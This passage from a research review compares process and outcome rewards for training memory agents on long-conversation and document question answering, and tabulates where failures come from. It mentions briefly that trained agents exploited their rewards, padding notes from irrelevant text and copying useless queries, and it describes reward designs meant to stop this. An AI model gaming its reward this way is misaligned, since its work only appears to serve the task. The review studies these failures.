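Agents may also neglect memory maintenance because its benefits come too late to be rewarded. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their controller gets no credit when merging or deleting old memories helps with a later task. Their controller is a small table of learned values, not a language model, but the same problem arises for any agent whose reward ends with the current task.

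### Do process rewards solve these problems?

AiO-Mem is a good system for examining process rewards because its memory policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, gets no reward for a correct final answer. Instead, a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model scores each decision to search, add a note, skip a result or stop, using the reference answer and the relevant evidence. AiO-Mem averages the scores within each type of decision and then across types, so an agent can't raise its reward just by making many searches.

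Wang, Lin and colleagues first trained the reward model to imitate rules about evidence, such as whether a new note cites a relevant turn that earlier notes had missed. They then trained it to prefer the judgements of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because a bad note can still cite the correct turn. In one example, the agent has to find out what Caroline saw at a council meeting about adoption. Its notes cite the correct turn about the meeting but include a sign and a building from a different event.

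In another example, the question is whether Melanie would enjoy Vivaldi's *The Four Seasons*. One attempt writes four notes that mostly repeat her liking for classical music, and the last one includes Vivaldi as though she had mentioned him. Another attempt records what she said and separately infers that she would like Vivaldi. Both attempts cite exactly the right turn, so a check of the citations can't distinguish them. The reward model gives the first 0.55 and the second 0.95.

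This shows that a process reward can detect padding and unsupported claims that a simpler one would miss. Wang, Lin and colleagues don't count notes with these flaws before and after training, so it is unclear whether the trained agent writes fewer of them. The reward model's scores also have a correlation of 0.958 with the share of relevant evidence, so its judgements about wording and repetition probably have limited influence.

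Training raised AiO-Mem's F1 on LoCoMo by 5.2 points, with gains of nearly 8 points on questions that combine several facts and 1 point on questions about time. Without the stage based on DeepSeek's judgements, the overall gain was 3.0 points. But no version of AiO-Mem was trained on final answers alone, so these results don't show that process rewards work better than an outcome reward.

ReMemR1 compares training on the outcome reward alone with training that adds step-level rewards. With the 3-billion-parameter model and 6,400 HotpotQA articles, the outcome reward alone gives 63.3% accuracy. Accuracy rises to 66.1% when step-level rewards supply a fifth of the advantage and falls to 52.0% when they supply four-fifths. With equal weights, training kept pace at first but collapsed partway through. Shi and colleagues blame noisy step-level scores that drew training away from correct answers.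 Sheng and colleagues report that the extra rewards in GRU-Mem also made training less stable and slower to converge.

Process rewards seem useful for correcting a failure that designers can define and label, such as updating notes after reading an irrelevant page, but they work less well for preventing failures in general. For example, rewarding an agent for stopping at the right moment saves a lot of time on most questions, but it also makes the agent stop too soon when a question requires it to find several things.

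### Which failures come from the harness?

The causes are easier to separate for some failures than for others. In the table, "forced" means that even a model making the best possible decisions would sometimes fail in that harness.

| Failure | Forced by the harness? | Evidence that training causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a fact before it matters | Yes, once the notes are full | None; the untrained model does much worse on long documents |
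| Filling notes from irrelevant chunks | No, although MemAgent must rewrite its notes each time | Good; GRU-Mem did this when nothing rewarded it for declining |
| Storing a false claim | No, but deleting the source makes it hard to correct | None; untrained models make similar mistakes |
| Helping mainly with familiar questions | No | Fair; training adds far more on HotpotQA than on a similar dataset |
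| Stopping before finding everything | Yes, if the number of items is unknown | Not tested without the reward for stopping |
| Copying a useless search query | No | Weak; two transcripts and a reward that permits it |

Keeping the original text would be the most direct remedy for dropped facts and uncorrected errors, and it requires no reinforcement learning. But the agent then has to store everything and search it again, which removes part of the appeal of overwrite memory.

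Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. ReMemR1 and GRU-Mem use models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and AiO-Mem's policy has 4 billion. The only before-and-after evidence of weak transfer comes from the 3-billion-parameter model, where most of the damage from bloated notes also occurs. Larger models trained to summarise their own work, such as GLM-5.2, may no longer have some of these problems, but nobody has published the same tests on them.
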